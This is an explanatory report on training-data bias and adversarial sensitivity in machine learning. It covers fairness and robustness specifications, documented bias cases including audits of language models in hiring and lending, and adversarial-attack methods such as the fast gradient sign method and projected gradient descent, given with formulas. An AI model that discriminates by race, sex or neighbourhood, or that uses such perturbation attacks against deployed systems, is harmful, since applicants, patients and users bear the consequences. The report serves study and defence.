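# Training-Data Bias and Adversarial Sensitivity in AI Engineering: Requirements, Testing and Formal Verification

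## What are training-data bias and adversarial sensitivity, and why do ordinary software methods miss them?

Training-data bias and adversarial sensitivity are two faults of software that learns its behaviour from data. Training-data bias is a systematic distortion in that data that makes the software's outputs wrong or unfair for some people or situations. Adversarial sensitivity is the software's tendency to change its output when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to an input. The review article *Trustworthy AI*, in *Communications of the ACM*, gives examples of both. Risk-assessment tools in US courts have shown bias against Black people, and corporate recruiting tools against women. One image classifier failed to recognise a stop sign with graffiti on it, and another labelled a benign skin lesion malignant after someone added noise to the image.

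Engineers look for faults in software mostly by testing it. The usual test for learned software measures average accuracy, and a system can score well on it despite having training-data bias, adversarial sensitivity, or both.

### Software without a written specification

The model quality chapter of Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) uses the running example of a program that takes a radiology scan and reports whether the patient has cancer. Nobody can write down rules that turn a grid of pixel brightnesses into a diagnosis, so developers collect scans that doctors have already diagnosed. Each diagnosis is the scan's label, and the labelled scans are the training data. A training algorithm starts from a general-purpose formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a neural network, the algorithm computes outputs for the training examples, compares them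 with the labels, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over many passes through the data (Shafique, Naseer and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Machine Learning Systems*). The formula with its final parameters is the model. A model that picks from a fixed list of answers, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", is a classifier.

A model could do well on its training data by memorising it, so developers keep back some labelled examples, called the test set, and measure the model's accuracy on them, which is the fraction of its answers that are correct.

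This differs from ordinary software testing in what counts as a failure. A function that returns the next calendar date has a specification. Since 1900 was not a leap year, the function has a bug if it returns 29 February for the day after 28 February 1900, no matter how many other dates it gets right. A cancer classifier has no such specification, although Kästner treats the labelled examples as a partial, implicit one. Kästner recommends that engineers stop speaking of "model bugs", since a single wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model, and instead ask whether the model is good enough for its purpose.

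Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, go further and propose that engineers treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. In their example, the developers of a driving system decide in advance that 40% of test images will show fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and they set target error rates for pedestrians and vehicles under each condition. Teams more commonly take whatever data they have and split it into a training part and a test part, so any distortion in the original collection ends up in both. If the labels are a company's past hiring decisions and those decisions were unfair to women, a model that repeats the unfairness is marked correct.

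The other standard methods of software quality assurance also miss these problems. Kästner's chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* covers unit tests, which check single functions, along with code coverage, code review and static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. These methods still help with the code around a model, but a fair neural network and an unfair one can run on identical code and differ only in their parameters. A reviewer can't detect bias by reading millions of numbers, and a coverage tool may report that a single input has exercised nearly every line. That leaves accuracy checks, such as the chapter's sample test, which passes whenever a model's accuracy on labelled data exceeds 90%.

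### What an average leaves out

Suppose the test set has 10,000 people, of whom 9,500 belong to a majority group and 500 to a minority. The model errs on 4% of the majority, which is 380 people, and on 20% of the minority, which is 100 people. The overall error is 480 out of 10,000:

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.8% + 1.0% = 4.8%

The model's error rate for the minority is five times its rate for the majority, yet the overall error rate is only 0.8 percentage points above the majority's. Accuracy is 95.2%, so the model passes the 90% test. A smaller group affects the overall rate even less. If a group made up 1% of the test set and the model were wrong about every member, the overall error rate would still be only 4.96%, assuming the same 4% for everyone else. Kästner points out that groups scarce in the training data, for which models often perform poorly, tend to be scarce in the test data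 too.

Accuracy averaged over everyone also mixes different kinds of error. If one person in 2,000 at a screening clinic has cancer, a program that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time but misses every case.

A team can calculate group error rates from its existing test results if the records show who belongs to which group. It cannot measure adversarial sensitivity this way, because the test set does not contain the altered inputs that would reveal it. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most 8 steps. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is 8/255 of the brightness range in this example. Each value then has up to 17 possible settings, so there are up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780, within the budget, and the accuracy figure includes the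 model's answer on only one of them, the original.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The model may well be right on nearly all other inputs, but an attacker needs only one on which it is wrong and can search for it, whereas ordinary data collection is very unlikely to find one by chance. Kuwajima and colleagues conclude that test data alone cannot measure robustness, and add that in safety-critical systems the worst case matters more than the average.

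Switching to a more refined average doesn't help. The area under the curve is a popular score that summarises a classifier's performance over all possible decision thresholds, but O'Reilly's *Debugging Machine Learning Systems for Safety and Performance* points out that on a whole test set it reveals almost nothing about discrimination or security weaknesses. Echeverría, Derr and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which testing is still largely limited to properties such as model performance and leaves out requirements that come from the surrounding system, such as robustness.

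### Two properties with the same form

If nobody can write down the right output for each input, it's not obvious what an engineer could require of a model beyond good average performance. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) ask how one could specify the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They advise specifying the behavior of the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object.

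Engineers can also test a model by comparing two of its outputs. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, 2022) gives the example of a bank's credit model. If the model denies a person a loan and that person's income then falls, the model should still deny the loan. An engineer can check this without knowing whether the person deserved the loan.

Local robustness is a rule of this kind. Write f for the model, x for an input (a list of numbers) and x′ for an altered copy. The model is locally robust at x, for the budget ε, if

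for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the list. If x is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) and x′ is (0.52, 0.20, 0.87), it equals 0.03, which is just within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). Using a different measure of distance would change which alterations the claim covers.

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people get the same decision. To make it precise, split the input into two parts, x = (s, n), where s holds the protected attributes (characteristics such as sex, race or age, on which the decision should not depend) and n holds everything else. The model is individually fair at x if

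for all x′ = (s′, n), f(x′) = f(x).

Under this definition, the decision stays the same when only the applicant's sex changes on the form. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes local fairness and local robustness as having much the same definition, differing mainly in how they measure distance between inputs. The paper's own fairness definition is stricter than the one above because it also lets the other attributes change by up to ε.

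Both rules require the same output for two inputs that people have judged to deserve the same treatment. That judgement comes from outside the model, because mathematics can't determine whether age is a protected attribute in car insurance, or whether 8/255 is a small change to an X-ray.

Neither rule requires the model's answers to be correct. A model that denies everyone a loan is perfectly robust and fair by these rules but useless, so the two properties supplement accuracy and can't replace it.

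Both definitions also concern one particular x. Global versions require the same thing for every x at once, and Athavale and colleagues show why this is awkward for robustness. Wherever a classifier's answer changes as its inputs vary continuously, some pairs of inputs on either side of the change lie arbitrarily close together, so a strict global rule would fail for almost any useful model. Athavale and colleagues therefore apply the rule only to inputs the model classifies with high confidence. The global versions are 2-safety properties, so checking them means reasoning about two runs of the model together, with both inputs free to vary.

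### Where the likeness ends

Even for a single x, individual fairness can be easier to check than robustness. With two sexes, five ethnic categories and 60 possible ages, an applicant has 600 versions, and a computer can try them all in moments, whereas it cannot try all 10^3780 images in a robustness check. If the other attributes may also change slightly, individual fairness becomes about as hard to check as robustness.

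The larger difference is that training-data bias causes errors on ordinary inputs, while adversarial sensitivity causes them on inputs that somebody has chosen. The cancer classifier will keep missing tumours in a group of patients whom its developers hardly sampled, day after day, even if nobody attacks it. A system might run for years without receiving an adversarial input, so the importance of adversarial sensitivity depends on whether anyone has the means and the motive to supply one.

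A single adversarial example proves that a model is not locally robust at that point, but a single misdiagnosis proves very little about bias, since every model makes mistakes. Bias is often visible only in group statistics. Group fairness requires a statistic such as the error rate to be nearly equal across groups, which is hard to judge when a group is small. If a test set includes 50 members of a group and the model errs on 10 of them, the measured error rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 33%.

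*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) compares checking robustness to optimisation, the search for the worst input, and checking group fairness to counting, because outcomes must be added up over a population. Exact counting is generally harder than optimisation. A group error rate can also change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same, whereas a robustness result at a given input x holds whoever uses the system.

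Individual fairness is a rule about bias, but a single counterexample refutes it, as with robustness. It also misses many cases of bias. A lender's model may ignore race but rely on postcode, which can act as a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for another). Changing the race on the form would then alter nothing, and the model would pass the check while rejecting one group far more often. Bias and adversarial sensitivity can also occur together. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) reports that for many models, small input changes flip predictions more easily for some groups than for others.

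### Requirements, tests and proofs

Engineers make three kinds of statement about these faults, and it's easy to take one for another.

A requirement states what must hold, such as "The classifier shall miss no more than 10% of cancers in any listed patient group" or "The label shall not change under any alteration within 8/255". Writing a requirement down gives no evidence that a model meets it. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) also argues that the field still needs a systematic process for working out requirements for learned systems.

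Testing means running the model on selected inputs. If a requirement covers every input in some set, one failure is enough to show that the model violates it, but even a thousand passes don't show that the model meets it on the untested inputs. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". When the requirement concerns a rate, such as a group's error rate, testing gives an estimate with a margin of error.

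Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually by computer, that a model meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. Seshia and colleagues describe the procedure as taking descriptions of the system and its environment, along with the property to check. The answer is yes or no, typically with a counterexample if it is no. For neural networks, the stated set is usually a bounded region of inputs, as Shafique and colleagues note, because the networks are too complex for a proof over all inputs. Proving local robustness for 1,000 test images therefore doesn't prove it for any other image.

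Local robustness and individual fairness are narrow specifications, and a proof can settle whether a model meets them. This is in some tension with Kästner's view that, because no specification exists, judging a model is a matter of validation (whether it suits the need) and not verification (whether it matches the specification). He is right that models lack a full specification, and validation is still needed to decide whether these narrow properties are the right ones to prove.

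*Trustworthy AI* adds that a proof about a learned model should state its assumptions about data, including data the model has not yet processed. A robustness proof can simply cover every alteration within the allowed limit. For fairness, the assumptions have to describe the people who will be subject to the system, and if that description is wrong, the conclusion may not hold even if the proof contains no errors.

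### "Responsible AI engineering"

Work on both faults is often called responsible AI engineering. RAIE 2025's *3rd International Workshop on Responsible AI Engineering* describes this as building adequate software engineering tools to support the responsible development of AI systems. Kästner's chapter *Responsible Engineering* says that no agreed definition exists and compares several organisations' lists of principles. Bias nearly always falls under fairness or non-discrimination, but adversarial sensitivity has no fixed place. In Microsoft's list, it could fall under either "reliability and safety" or "privacy and security". The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines list "technical robustness and safety" separately from "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Kästner discusses attacks on models under security and bias under fairness. *Trustworthy AI* lists robustness and fairness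 together, as properties that one might hope to prove of the model itself.

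## How does bias in training data reach a model's decisions, and what harm has it done?

Training fits a model to labelled examples, so the model also learns distortions in those examples or their labels, even if nobody intended them or made a programming mistake. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, gathered 231 passages on the causes of unfairness from company reports, blogs and similar documents. Data that represents people badly was a frequent cause, along with flaws in model design and human judgement. The cause matters because collecting more data corrects only some distortions.

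### Too few examples of a group

Training usually minimises the total error over all examples, so a group's influence grows with its share of the data. For example, a disease might push a blood marker above 50 in most patients, but only above 40 in a group that makes up 2% of the training set. A model with a single cut-off will put it near 50, because a cut-off of 40 would cause false alarms among the other 98%. It will miss patients in the small group who have readings between 40 and 50. A more flexible model can learn a separate cut-off for the group, but has to estimate it from only a few cases.

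Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the best-known study of such a gap, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by skin type with a dermatologist's help, and submitted them to commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The programs' overall error rates were between 6.3% and 12.1%. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were 20.8% with Microsoft's program, 34.5% with Face++ and 34.7% with IBM's. Random guessing would have an error rate of 50%.

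Buolamwini and Gebru could not see the companies' training data, so their study is better evidence of the gap than of its cause. They did find that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public collections of faces that researchers used as standard tests. In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provided stronger evidence about the cause by testing 189 programs that match faces to identities. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. However, programs developed in Asia showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces, presumably because their developers had trained them on more Asian faces.

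The companies responded quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, Microsoft stopped selling the technology to US police, and Amazon did the same, initially for a year.

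A false identity match can do much more serious harm than a wrong gender label. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a face recognition program matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry security image. The city later paid him $300,000. This case alone can't show that the program would have been more accurate with a white face, and the police also skipped basic checks.

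### Past discrimination recorded as the right answer

When a model's labels are past human decisions, its accuracy measures how often it agrees with the people who made them. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that a member of staff had fitted to the selectors' past choices. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, *British Medical Journal*, 1988) reports that the program agreed with the selectors in 90% to 95% of cases and, like them, marked down women and people with non-European names. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, concluded that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview because of their sex or race.

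The program was simple by today's standards, but a neural network trained on the same decisions would have the same problem. More data would only have made the program match the selectors' decisions more closely.

### A label that measures the wrong thing

Often nobody has recorded the quantity that a decision depends on, so developers choose a proxy as the label. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019) studied a commercial program that picks patients for extra care, such as additional nursing attention. Hospitals want to give this care to the sickest patients, but the developers had trained the program to predict each patient's costs for the following year, which are easy to read from insurance claims.

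Sicker patients generally cost more to treat, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The model therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, using medical records to measure health directly. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had had equal chances of scoring above it.

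This is among the clearest documented cases of harm because hospitals were using the program on real patients. Tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year, according to an industry estimate. The study measured who qualified for help but did not measure how many people became sicker without it.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In an October 2019 letter, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the program, to stop using it unless the company could show that the program did not discriminate.

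### Uneven measurement

A well-chosen quantity can still be measured less accurately in some people. A pulse oximeter, for example, is a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared its readings with blood tests. When the clip showed 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the blood test showed a dangerous level below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% from White patients.

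A triage model that receives these readings will underestimate how ill some Black patients are. Equal numbers of Black and White patients in the training set would not correct this. If doctors also used the clip to decide who was ill, the labels would contain the same error, and testing against them would not reveal it. Developers can introduce a similar error while preparing data. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of adjusting images to a common standard, which can suppress features that matter for certain groups.

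### Feedback from the model's own decisions

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police records start with 11 offences in district A and 10 in district B. Each day a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol records one offence wherever it goes. After 30 days the records show 41 offences in A and still 10 in B. The new data appears to confirm that A has more crime, but the gap grew only because the program sent the patrol there every day.

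In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on Oakland's records of drug offences. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although health surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, not a record of what any police force did. Police data also includes calls from the public, which do not depend on where patrols go and should weaken the feedback loop between patrols and crime records.

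In lending, missing data sustains the feedback loop. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if its model wrongly rejects most of a group, the bank will collect little of the repayment data that would show the error.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to remove race or sex from the data. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race at all. To see why the remedy fails, write y for the past decision, s for the protected attribute and n for everything else about a person. A model trained to predict y from n alone learns, at best, the average decision among people with the same n:

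E[y | n] = Σₛ P(s | n) × E[y | n, s]

The term P(s | n) is the probability of belonging to each group given the other features. If those features predict the group well, the model's output is close to what it would be with the attribute included.

For example, suppose loan officers approved 70% of White applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants. Applicants from one neighbourhood are 90% White, and applicants from another of the same size are 90% Black. A model that sees only the neighbourhood will learn approval rates of 68% and 52%. Across both neighbourhoods, it would approve 66.4% of White applicants and 53.6% of Black applicants, which keeps 12.8 points of the original 20-point gap. Adding more features that correlate with race would preserve more of the gap.

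Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had trained an experimental recruiting program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but could not rule out that the program would penalise others, and Amazon gave up the project. Amazon said its recruiters never used the program to evaluate candidates.

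Language models can pick up even subtler hints of race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college alumni network to anonymous résumés. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse when deciding whom to interview. College names also suggest prestige, as Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, but the preference shrank when they suppressed internal signals for race that they had located using a separate set of texts.

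Deleting the attribute stops a model from using it directly, but also makes the remaining bias harder to find, since nobody can compare error rates between groups without knowing who belongs to each group.

### What audits of language models have found

Developers train a language model first on a huge body of text and then further, often on people's ratings of its answers. They also use this second stage to suppress bias. The training data has no single column of labels for an auditor to inspect, so most researchers borrow a method that economists developed for testing employers. They submit two applications that differ only in a cue such as the name, and compare the decisions. This can show that the cue affects the decision, but not which part of the training caused the effect.

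Studies of hiring bias in language models conflict, and the direction of the bias has changed over time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a distinctively Black name on one profile and a distinctively White name on the other. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 from 2023, chose White names for a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 newer models, four showed no significant gap and nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results lose significance after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

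Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and then came closer to neutral. Among the OpenAI models they cite, GPT-3.5 favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) showed no clear gap on race or sex. But only one model represents 2023, so this is weak evidence for a trend across generations.

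Other studies have found the same reversal, with models favouring women or Black candidates. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias in simple tests that included an instruction not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10%, they found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates. They also read the models' written reasoning, including that for 63 résumés where the decision had flipped, and found no mention of race or sex.

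Salary estimates, by contrast, can favour men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups, and gave them to five models. Every model estimated higher pay for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also differed in wording. A man might be described as a "technical lead" and a woman as a "people manager". When the wording was identical, in a subset of 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect that effect, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, and an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead and a people manager differently. Differences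 by race were less consistent.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that assertive, "agentic" wording in a job advertisement lowered women's scores, while communal wording partly reversed the penalty.

The largest gaps in the recent studies come from lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model assessed every application twice, once with its true neighbourhood data and once with data from a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. Three models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often in most comparisons. The gap was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods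 in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications with the true neighbourhood data and 34.0% with the White neighbourhood's data. Instructing the models to avoid bias did not reliably help.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, and its largest significant difference was 2.3 points. But when it rejected both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood one, a difference that an audit counting only approvals would have missed. The longer list would give that applicant more to fix before applying again.

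Two features of the design limit how far the mortgage result applies to actual borrowers. The prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority percentage as a number, an explicit cue that a careful lender would leave out. Real lenders had also rejected every application used, so the applications were probably closer to the borderline than average.

Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more strongly than any other model tested in Gao and colleagues' hiring study, but it had the widest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage study. So it makes little sense to call a language model biased or unbiased in general. Each result applies to a model with a particular task, cue and prompt, and an employer or a bank can't rely on someone else's audit of the same model for a different use.

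In medicine, it is often harder to say which group a difference harms, because more treatment isn't always better. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social details. By this account, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups, and advanced scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes. No clinical reason explained these differences. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women. These experiments used invented or standardised cases, so they measure a risk to patients, not injuries that have occurred.

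### Mobley v. Workday

A closely watched American lawsuit against Workday has not yet produced a finding of bias. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them, and that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé names Morehouse College. He also alleges that the screening tools rely on biased training data. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports the plaintiffs' claim that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this.

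The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the central claims go ahead. Judge Rita Lin held that a software company may be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate the job of rejecting candidates to it. She wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". A court takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at that stage, so the order did not decide whether they were. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose. The claim of disparate impact, that a seemingly neutral practice harms some groups more than others, remained, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case history.

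In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). That figure does not show how many of the rejected applications the disputed AI features had scored.

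*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes a further ruling by Lin on 22 June 2026. She allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed, on procedural grounds, a claim brought on behalf of Asian Americans. Workday called the allegations false and said that its technology looks only at qualifications and makes no hiring decisions.

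In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Workday's reply of 10 November from the court filings. Workday opposes certification and asks Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that, for most of these people, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

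One of Workday's arguments addresses cause and effect. The company says applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible, but most applications to any employer end in rejection or silence, so applicants' recollections are a poor basis for it. Complete records of scores and decisions, with applicants' race and age, would be far better evidence for either side.

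### Does the model only reflect the world?

Bias can't always be excused by the common objection that a model merely reflects real differences between groups. Sometimes the output is simply wrong, as when a program classifies a woman as a man. In the health case the differences were real: the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, and Black patients did cost less. But hospitals wanted to find the sick, and for that purpose the accurate predictions were misleading. Maghool and Ceravolo point out that bias exists only relative to some reference, so anyone who calls a model unbiased should first name the quantity it is supposed to match.

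The objection is stronger when the label measures the right thing. If a lender's model predicts missed payments equally well for two groups, and one group misses more payments, the different approval rates need not come from a fault in the data. Whether the lender may or should act on the difference in missed payments is a question of law and policy.

To tell these situations apart, an auditor needs a measure of the target that is independent of the suspect process, such as the medical records Obermeyer and colleagues used. The auditor then compares people from different groups who received the same score. If one group is sicker, or repays more often, the score understates that group's need or creditworthiness. A lender cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it may have to approve a small random sample of them to find out.

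### Is the model less biased than people?

Another defence is that the model has some bias but so do the people it replaces, whose record is poor. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries that found widespread ethnic discrimination in hiring. They also cite an American experiment with over 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites research on recruitment platforms where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contacts. Several of the models that Gao and colleagues tested had smaller gaps than these employers.

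In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated a model that would advise New York judges on whom to release before trial. The model could have cut pre-trial offences (a term that here covers missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, while also reducing racial disparities. To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, they used differences in leniency between judges.

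But a smaller average gap isn't enough to show that using a program is better. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, whereas a program may make the same mistake at every firm that uses it. Workday says it has more than 11,500 organisations as customers. In many firms, a recruiter sees the program's ranking before deciding, so the relevant comparison is between recruiters who use the program and recruiters who don't.

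An employer could compare the two processes by randomly assigning incoming applications to them and recording each applicant's group, who got an interview, and how those hired later performed. Performance ratings from the same managers might carry the old bias, so the employer would also need a measure such as sales or error counts. It would have to interview some applicants rejected by each process to tell which one was turning away good candidates.

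## Why can a tiny change to an input flip a model's output, and what harm can follow?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that accurate image classifiers fail when someone changes the pixels in a particular way, by amounts too small to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. To find one, they took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the change r that minimised

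c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every brightness value in its normal range. The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second grows as the model moves away from answering l. The constant c sets the balance between them.

Random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read a handwritten digit still left a network with 51% accuracy, while much smaller, deliberately chosen changes reduced accuracy to 0%. Other networks, including some trained on different examples, often misclassified the same deliberately altered images.

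### Many small changes add up

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. Suppose it reads the 3,072 brightness values of a small colour image, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the perturbation budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.031.

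An attacker who wants a lower score darkens every value with a positive weight and brightens every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.031 × 0.01, or about 0.0003. But all of them push the same way, so with n inputs and weights of average size m the total is

ε × m × n = 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

An image's score drops from 0.5 to −0.46, so the model no longer classifies it as a cat, although no pixel value changed by more than about 3% of the brightness range.

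If a coin flip instead decides the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.017. Changing the model's output for the same image by chance would take a shift nearly 29 times that size, which will never happen in practice. The aligned change is √n times as strong as the random one, so the gap widens with input size, from a factor of 55 here to 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

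Engineers build neural networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity is enough to make the networks sensitive to tiny changes in their input.

### Finding the change with gradients

A network has no single list of weights for an attacker to read off. It does have a gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the model's loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output is from the correct label y, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise it:

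maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the loss were exactly linear in the input, the best change would be the one from the cat example, a full step of ε for every value in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient calculation, about as much work as a single training step on one image. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to turn a photograph of a panda into one that a network labelled a gibbon with over 99% confidence. On handwritten digits, they allowed a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel, which still left the digits readable. A simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, and a neural network misclassified 89.4%. Averaging the answers of twelve networks still gave an error rate of 91.1%.

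One big step can overshoot, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

α is the step size, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. If a brightness value starts at 0.500 and each step adds 0.010, the fourth step would take it to 0.540, so Π sets it to 0.531. To aim for a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

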